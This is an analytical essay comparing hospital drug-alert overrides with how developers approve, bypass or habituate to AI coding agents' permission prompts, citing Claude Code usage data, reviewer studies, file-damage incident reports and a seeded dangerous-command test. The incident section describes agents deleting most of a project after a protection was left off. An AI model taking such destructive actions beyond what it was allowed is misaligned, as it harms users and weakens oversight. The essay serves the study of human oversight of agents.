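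Allow rules need an expiry more than session bypass does, because they outlive the session and users may forget them. A rule that the agent hasn't used for a month could lapse, and the user would see only one extra prompt if she needed it again. For rules in regular use, the maker could try several expiry periods and record how many users renew under each. Counting renewals instead would let the people who renew most often dominate the result, as daily visitors to misconfigured sites may have done in Chrome's experiment.

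## Hospital drug alerts: override records and trials of forced stops

Browser and car records show how often people override a protection, but seldom whether they were right to. Hospital records can help show both, because a reviewer can open the patient's chart afterwards and judge each override. Some clinicians also see about 20 alerts a working day, much closer to a developer's 50 permission prompts than to a Chrome user's one certificate warning a month.

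When a doctor or nurse practitioner orders a drug by computer, the software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies and sometimes test results. If it finds a conflict, it shows an alert. The clinician can cancel or change the order, or override the alert, often after picking a reason from a menu. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before".

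A drug alert appears only when a rule detects a possible danger, whereas an agent in Manual mode prompts the user about every test run. But the rule often lacks facts that the clinician knows, so many alerts are still false alarms.

### Many overrides are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about potentially harmful drug combinations. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts on average, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

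Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors checked a sample of overrides against the patients' charts and published guidelines to judge whether each was clinically appropriate. The table shows results from one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, for six of its eight kinds of alert. The study covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
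| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Recorded allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Patient already takes the drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Drug is not on the preferred list | 85.0% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Interaction with another drug | 60.2% | 12% |
| Poor kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but nearly all the allergy overrides were appropriate and few of the kidney overrides were. Override rates alone would have made the two kinds of alert look equally useful.

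Judgements of appropriateness also vary widely between studies. In a 2016 study in intensive care units, clinicians overrode 87% of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged none of those overrides appropriate. In a 2017 study, also in intensive care, clinicians overrode 92%, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. In primary care, Slight, Seger and colleagues judged 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 2013). The studies covered different patients and software, but their reviewers may also have applied different standards. Where studies report how often two reviewers agreed, agreement was high, but this shows only that people who share a set of criteria apply it consistently.

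An appropriate override doesn't prove that the clinician read the alert. If 92% of allergy alerts are needless, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will be right 92% of the time. The share of appropriate overrides therefore reflects the quality of the alerts more than the doctor's attention. A seeded test prompt would measure attention more directly. Five of the 23 studies also looked at adverse drug effects, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding an increase with inappropriate overrides.

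In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) also infer from Nanji's figures that clinicians had not simply stopped reading alerts. If they had, they should have overridden all eight kinds at similar rates, but the rates ran from 24% to 85%. Overrides of interaction alerts were among the worst, though not the most frequent. Ray and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have underestimated interactions in particular, in which case stating the danger more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the rates may also differ because it's easier to cancel a duplicate order than to find a different drug.

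"Alert fatigue" is the usual name for the problem in hospitals, but researchers seldom say how they would recognise it. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, one gave a working definition, which measured fatigue by the number of alerts. Three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two causes of alert fatigue. One was cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what is relevant. The other was desensitization, their term for habituation to an alert over time.

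The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and nearly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. The clearest results concern the reminders, because the acceptance rate for drug alerts had almost no room to fall.

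| Difference between clinicians | Difference in reminder acceptance |
| :--- | :--- |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeated reminders 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |
| 100 more visits a year | No reliable difference |

These differences are relative and adjusted for the other factors. A "repeat" was a reminder that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug alerts. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a rough proxy for false alarms because they could not check more than a million alerts by hand.

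Clinicians may read every reminder but have time to act on only some of them. This explanation is simpler than the idea that extra reminders make them careless, and it fits the 30% figure nearly as well. A clinician who gets the median 3.2 reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.64 per visit. With one more reminder per visit, her expected acceptance rate falls to 14% and she acts on 0.59, so the amount of recommended care she provides hardly changes.

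The link between repeats and overrides may exist partly because overrides cause repeats. If a clinician overrides a vaccine reminder, the patient is still unvaccinated, so the reminder will probably return at a later visit. Clinicians who override more would then receive more repeats. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. This gap could come from inattention, or from doctors who had a good reason to override the first reminder and still had it when the reminder returned.

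The higher acceptance among clinicians who saw more drug alerts doesn't fit a simple overload theory well. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains it, such as patients who take many medicines. They also found that the number of patients or visits a year had no effect. But annual totals can't show whether a clinician was rushed or tired on a particular afternoon, so they are weak evidence against fatigue.

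The researchers tested for habituation by looking at reminders introduced during the study. If clinicians habituate, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Only six reminders had enough data, from 46 clinicians, and only one, for flu vaccination in people over 65, followed that pattern. Its decline probably came from patients who said they had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

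Ancker and colleagues conclude that the data don't support desensitization, but their test could easily have missed it. The test included no drug alerts, and it used monthly rates, although attention often drops most over the first few exposures. These clinicians were also used to thousands of other alerts a year. If habituation spreads between messages that look alike, as Vance and colleagues found with computer notifications, the clinicians may never have given a new reminder their full attention, in which case its acceptance rate would not have started high and then fallen.

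Other studies have mixed results. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial by Embi and Leonard in which an alert prompted doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. This is consistent with habituation, but doctors may also have become surer which patients would not qualify. An earlier review of override rates found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, the number of less important alerts shown at the same time was the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides. This is better evidence of overload than a low acceptance rate, because expert reviewers had judged those overrides to be mistakes.

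Later work has not settled the matter. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses* (Murad, Tsugawa, Elashoff and colleagues, 2022) followed a single depression-screening alert while the health system added competing ones. Ray and colleagues cite that study and Ancker's as evidence that the relationship between the number of alerts and acceptance is inconsistent and nonlinear.

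*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) examined the role of habit, using 66,049 appearances of one alert to 1,152 hospital physicians. The physicians dismissed 91.2% of them, 72.5% in under three seconds. Three seconds is little time to consider a patient's treatment, but it's enough to recognise a familiar alert and remember why it doesn't apply, so speed alone can't distinguish habit from a quick and sensible decision.

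Timing probably accounts for some overrides too. In the interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff typically described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One had opened the chart for a specific purpose and said that updating the patient's resuscitation status "right then is not a priority". Most of the reminders in Ancker's study also appeared when the chart was opened.

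### A stop that worked too well

A hospital where clinicians override most alerts could make the alerts harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Their software blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because a hard stop would allow no exceptions.

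The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new stop or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

| Group | Alerts | Drug not reordered within ten minutes |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Usual practice | 148 | 13.5% |
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 57.2% |

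The trial began in August 2006, but the university's ethics board halted it after six months because four patients in the group with the new stop had been given a needed drug late. Two were waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the trial because it was so sure the stop would work that it considered leaving the other patients with the usual practice unethical.

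Clinicians dropped 111 of the 194 orders, compared with about 26 expected at the usual success rate. The stop therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders, with one known delay for every 21 of them. Whether this benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 combinations would have caused serious bleeding, which the trial did not measure. Some patients need both drugs. After the trial, about 300 a year received them at the university's hospitals, including some with HIV.

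The ten-minute measure may also overstate how well the stop worked. It counts the stop as a success even when the clinician wrongly abandoned the order or entered it again an hour later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a study of other drug alerts, used a stricter definition, counting an identical order within 48 hours as an override. Many physicians who appeared to have heeded an alert had reordered the same drug.

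The trial is evidence that a rare and demanding stop changes decisions, but it provides almost no evidence about how the effect fades with repetition. The two groups saw 342 alerts in total, fewer than one for every five clinicians, so hardly anyone could have got used to the stop. If a hospital put the same stop on every interaction alert, clinicians might complete the certification as automatically as they now pick "will monitor".

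An agent's maker would face the same trade-off with a forced stop. If the agent has to wait a day to delete `old-build`, the developer loses little. If her web shop has crashed and the agent is trying to restore yesterday's version, a stop that she can't quickly clear could do more harm than the mistake it guards against.

### A reason that other people can read

Many hospitals ask clinicians for a reason when they override an alert, but the answers are not very informative. At one Saudi hospital, physicians overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). They most often chose the menu reason "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27.1%). Choosing either takes a click or two and doesn't show whether anyone later monitored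 the patient or changed the dose.

Meeker and colleagues tested a more demanding request in a 2016 trial on antibiotic prescribing for coughs, colds, flu and similar infections that antibiotics don't help. Over 18 months, 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles each received one or more of three interventions, or none. One asked clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic to write a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. Another suggested alternative treatments on screen, and the third sent clinicians monthly emails comparing them with the colleagues who prescribed least.

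Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group. It fell significantly further with written justifications and with the emails, but not with suggested alternatives. The suggestions also appeared in the electronic record, so an extra message on the screen probably doesn't explain the effect of the justifications.

To write a reason, a clinician has to think of one herself instead of picking an acceptable one from a menu. The reason has to describe this patient, so last week's answer may not fit. Typing also takes longer, and a colleague may later read a weak excuse under her name. The trial did not compare visible justifications with private ones, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the extra effort and how much from knowing that colleagues might read the reason. The emails succeeded without adding any work to a prescription, which suggests that clinicians'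 standing among their peers matters. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* also found, across randomised trials in children, that accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

*Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, reports that the effect of written justifications did not last through the 12 months after the prompts stopped.

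| Intervention that had ended | Inappropriate prescribing at the end of the trial | A year later |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Some clinicians received more than one intervention, so the researchers adjusted for the overlap between groups. After a year, only the clinicians who had received the emails still did significantly better than the control group. The written justification seems to have worked mainly by changing the decision at hand, and clinicians drifted back to their earlier prescribing when nobody asked for one. That is a drawback for a hospital that wants to teach better prescribing, but an agent's maker could accept it more easily because the agent can keep prompting for one.

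A developer who works alone has no colleague to read her reasons, so writing down a reason for an override would take effort and have little other effect. On a team, the agent could attach her reason for a risky override to the project's shared history. She might have an AI model write the reason, which would remove most of the effort and thought, but her colleagues could still see what she had approved.

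### Removing alerts that do not help

Hospitals can also show fewer alerts without changing the override. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the common methods were to alert only for the more severe or clinically relevant interactions, and to account for the patient's circumstances and test results.

Some false alarms come from rules that are too broad. Software that checks for drug interactions needs a limit on how far apart two drugs can be taken and still count as taken together. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) describes how the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium tried to cut false alarms by fitting this interval to the interaction instead of using one broad interval. The study tracked the number of alerts per 100 prescriptions. For allergies, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for records that a patient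 has tolerated the drug. Clinicians often give that reason when they override an allergy alert, so software that could find it in the chart would not need to prompt them.

Other alerts are useful but reach the wrong person or come at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a message that asked hospital doctors to check a new patient's home medicines but also appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another version appeared if the doctor began the check before the pharmacist had finished. A high override rate can help a hospital find such faults, though it doesn't identify the cause.

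Filtering out irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate without making clinicians more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists had accepted 70 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still accept the same 70, now out of 500, and the override rate would be 86%. Chrome's longer exceptions could raise adherence in the same way, by removing repeat warnings. Filtering can also help when the override rate stays high, because it reduces interruptions. In studies pooled in 2024, clinicians still overrode 90% of interaction alerts after hospitals had substantially cut the number of alerts, but they were interrupted less often.

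Little is known about whether filtering alerts makes patients safer. Only five of O'Sullivan's 44 studies measured clinical outcomes, and a filter can remove an alert that would have prevented harm. The danger of removing alerts also depends on how much good they were doing. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, that compared care with and without interaction alerts for 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of the intended change in prescribing, but did not significantly reduce deaths or the adverse interactions they targeted (odds ratio for adverse interactions 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a moderate increase in harm.

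*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports more favourable results. It covered 69 studies of a wider range of alerts, including warnings about doses and laboratory results, and most of the studies that measured patient outcomes found a benefit. The evidence was especially good for alerts about adjusting doses to kidney function, perhaps because clinicians recognise how much those adjustments matter. In one of the studies that found no benefit, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart operations.

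## How people use permission settings in deployed AI agents

Makers of AI agents know what their users clicked but seldom whether the click was right, whereas hospitals can check an override against the patient's chart. The fullest published records are Anthropic's, on Claude Code. They cover the months before auto mode became the default, and Anthropic used some of them to argue for that change.

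### Approvals, saved rules and bypass

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97%.

| What users did in Claude Code | Share |
| :--- | :--- |
| Approved a permission prompt (March report) | 93% of prompts |
| Approved a permission prompt (August report) | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
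| Had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand, as of June | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had ever used session bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started in session bypass | 25% of interactive sessions |

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively. That may be true, but users who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who refuses only the dangerous one approves 99.9%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's API are irreversible. The share could be higher among the actions Claude Code asks permission for, since many harmless actions don't trigger a prompt. If it were the same, a user who refused only irreversible actions would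 approve 99.2% of prompts. Many of the commands users refuse are probably unhelpful rather than dangerous.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% means refusals fell by more than half. Users becoming more habituated to the prompts would explain that, but over the same months the agent also improved and people gave it different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that between October 2025 and April 2026 the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%. A fair comparison would hold the kind of work and the version of the agent constant.

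Users rejected plans 13 times as often as single commands, so they don't automatically approve whatever the agent shows them. Ray and colleagues drew a similar inference from clinicians' uneven override rates. The gap may reflect how people divide the work with the agent. In the 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A developer may have firm views on whether to rebuild the checkout page but no opinion on which command lists its files. Users can also reject a plan simply to ask for a better one. We therefore can't use the 39% to estimate how many commands a developer would refuse if she read them all.

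The approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. Of the active command-line users, 5% had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. Together, these users make up about 97% of those who had created a shell rule by hand, so it seems that hardly anyone who wrote a rule kept it narrow. The share of users with such broad rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

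The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it combines very different choices. A user who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` counts the same as one who works in bypass mode every day.

The 25% figure could mean that a quarter of users start every session in bypass, or that all users start a quarter of their sessions that way. The difference matters for deciding how long bypass should last, because it would show whether people who use bypass want it always or only occasionally. Anthropic could tell these cases apart by counting each user's bypass sessions.

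### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic's February study compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until the agent next stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

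Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. In Manual mode, a user can stop the agent by answering "No" to an approval prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt it. Once she switches approvals off, interrupting is the main way to stop it. She might ignore fifty harmless commands and step in when the agent starts rewriting the wrong module. On this view, she has moved her attention from single actions to the work as a whole. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight requires people to be able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules requiring them to approve every action.

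A change of mode could produce the whole rise in interruptions only if people behaved very differently in the two kinds of session. If 20% of new users' sessions and 40% of experienced users' sessions ran without approvals, and interruption rates within each kind of session stayed the same, then

0.2a + 0.8m = 5%

0.4a + 0.6m = 9%

where a is the share of turns people interrupt without approvals and m is the share they interrupt with them. The solution is a = 21% and m = 1%. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more often within the same mode.

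Experienced users may be watching more closely, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may also be attempting harder tasks that need more input. Every new user started with approvals on, so some of the shift may just be people finding the setting they prefer. The experienced users were also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who dislike supervising an agent, or who had a bad accident early on, would seldom get that far.

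Interruptions also serve a different purpose from permission prompts. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to do something dangerous. A user can stop an hour-long misguided rewrite early, but a deletion command such as `rm -rf old-build` may finish before she has read it.

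It is also unclear whether a higher interruption rate is a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as encouraging. Both readings may be right, but if so, the number of interruptions alone can't show whether people are supervising well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps uninterrupted, but this is equally hard to interpret because most steps may need no interruption.

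*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial, independent check on Anthropic's results. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, which is close to the rate Anthropic found for new users. The rate was stable over the months of the study, but this doesn't conflict with Anthropic's results because the study tracked changes by date, not by each user's experience.

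These developers corrected the agent far more often than they interrupted it. They responded to the finished work with a correction, a rejection or a failure report after roughly 46% of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent had written more than 99% of the code they saved to the project, so people who let the agent write nearly all the code still check whether the result works.

Users may be worse at checking whether the agent's work is safe than whether it functions. Code from those sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, according to an automated scanner, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a security flaw is usually harder to notice than a broken button, which a developer can find by clicking it. Correcting the finished work also comes too late to prevent a deletion or a leaked password.

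### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred with and without manual approval. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database.

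Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode may have caused this difference by blocking actions that people would have approved. But these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions because those run longer and contain more actions. If they flagged fewer auto mode sessions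 than manual ones, auto mode's true advantage would be larger than it appears.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional at the time. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, and mistakes in that work are more likely to reach severity 7. The manual group may also have included people whose broad allow rules let their most dangerous commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends those rules.

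The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether reading prompts works. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids the problem of users choosing their mode, because it gave the same dangerous commands to people and the automated reviewer.

### Repeated reviews of agents' code

Records that follow the same people over time are a better source on habituation. The best available records cover pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a reviewer can approve, send back or simply comment on. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers sorted these reviews into tenths by how many reviews the reviewer had already done.

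| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22%. These figures pool people who did very different numbers of reviews, so it is safer to compare the first and second halves of each person's reviews. In that comparison, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, and 28% became less so.

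Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before. But people comment mostly when they find something to criticise, so if the code improved, a reviewer who still read every line would also approve more and comment less. An approval also needs less explanation than a request for changes, so some of the correlation would exist whatever the cause.

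The code the agents wrote may well have improved, since their makers updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time by fitting a model to each person's reviews, and found that experience mattered more. The two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, which makes easier tasks a less likely explanation, but size is a poor guide to quality, which they didn't measure directly.

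In the same projects, approvals of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. A general increase in leniency therefore doesn't explain the rise. Simple habituation doesn't easily explain it either, because habituation tends to spread to similar stimuli, and reviewers respond to human and agent pull requests in much the same way on the same site. Better agent code, or growing trust in it, explains the contrast more directly.

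Among reviewers who handled more than one agent, approvals rose by about 9 or 10 points for each of the three agents with enough data. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a change in the reviewers, since an improvement in one agent wouldn't raise approvals of the others. But the same rise could occur if all three agents improved that year.

The median wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the later half. This includes time in the queue, so a longer wait doesn't mean that reviewers spent longer examining each pull request. Longer queues may themselves make people skim. If so, the remedy would be fewer pull requests per person. Rotating the reviewers, which Yu and colleagues suggest, would then help only if it also cut their workload.

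Even if reviewers did habituate to agents' code, they might treat permission prompts differently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing the code can't replace reading the prompts, because a command that deletes a folder or reads a password file may leave no trace in the code.

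### What developers say about their own attention

Only users can say why they pressed "Yes" to a permission prompt, though they may not know. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
| :--- | :--- |
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
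| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check writing, deletion or extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The answers depend on the question, as 70.1% of the same people said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions. Few people like to admit carelessness, so Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. Participants came from professional contacts, online communities and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

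In the interviews, people gave distinct reasons for approving requests without reading them. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". That could be habituation or learned trust. Another objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Some relied on a sandbox, and others were rushing to deliver something. A redesigned prompt might help the first person, but it wouldn't help someone with a deadline in three hours.

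Most respondents said they read selectively. Wu and colleagues also found that approval without close review varied with the type of action. They asked developers about seven types, and 64% often approved at least one without close review. The share for a single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers with more reason to be careful reported reviewing actions less closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many prompts they approve. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals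 without close review for six of the seven types of action. People weighing effort against risk should review more closely in these cases, unless they have other protections. The findings also suggest that warning users about past accidents may not be enough to make them read prompts.

In a survey, developers who gave agents more independence approved more actions without close review and used no more safeguards than other developers. This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users replace approvals with another form of oversight. But the survey covered self-reported habits at a single point in time, so it can't show how anyone's supervision changed.

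The sample may also look more careful than developers in general. Wu and colleagues excluded 251 submissions because people had finished the survey too quickly. Many were probably fraudulent attempts to collect the payment, but excluding everyone who clicks through fast also removes some of the people most relevant to a survey about unread prompts.

### Reports of damaged files

Public reports show what can happen after a careless approval or an override. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from GitHub. They classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports and Codex for 61.

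The user's review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge; some reports involved both. These categories also overlap with other causes, since the model made a mistake in 168 reports and the agent's built-in protections failed in 218. A prompt would therefore not necessarily have prevented all 80 accidents that involved automatic approval.

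The reports also don't show how risky automatic approval is. Measuring the risk would require the number of harmful sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode, for the same products over the same period. These reports come from 13 products over two years, and nobody knows how many sessions they were drawn from. Automatic approval appears in 28% of them, and Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code users ran 20% to over 40% of their sessions that way, but the similarity of those figures doesn't show that switching off approvals adds no risk.

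Public reports are also a biased sample of accidents, because someone has to notice the damage, trace it to the agent and write about it. In 83% of the reports that include when the user noticed the damage, the user noticed at once. Security researchers found most of the known silent password leaks by looking for them, so similar leaks elsewhere may never be reported. A user who lost files in bypass mode may be too embarrassed to post about it, while one who lost them despite saying "No" has a strong reason to complain. Public reports also usually leave out cases where a careful user refused a dangerous command, because no damage followed.

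The reports are more useful for showing how protections fail. One user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its delete protection to remove duplicate files. The protection was still off after that job, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another case, Codex showed a user a long shell script and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite files in place. Even a prompt with a short command, such as `python3 setup.py`, may not reveal what the script does.

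Reading a prompt carefully doesn't help if it lacks the information the user needs. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets the agent work but holds back its changes until the user has seen which files it altered and accepts the result. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the file system as without it, and they needed fewer responses from the user. With this system, the developer would see that `old-build` was gone while she could still restore it. She might accept the list of changes without reading it too, but she would get it once per task instead of a prompt at every command.

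## Controlled tests of people reviewing AI agents' actions

In an experiment, researchers can supply a dangerous command and observe how people respond. Usage records rarely show this, because few commands are dangerous and nobody labels the ones that are. Anthropic ran the largest such experiment on a coding agent, with 1,053 people. Smaller studies have varied who sets the rules, what the prompt shows and when it appears.

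### One dangerous command per tester

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving this seeded test prompt did nothing harmful. Anthropic then checked what auto mode, its automated review, would have done with the same commands.

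The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and automated review blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that automated review blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that automated review allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Automated review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
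| Automated review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

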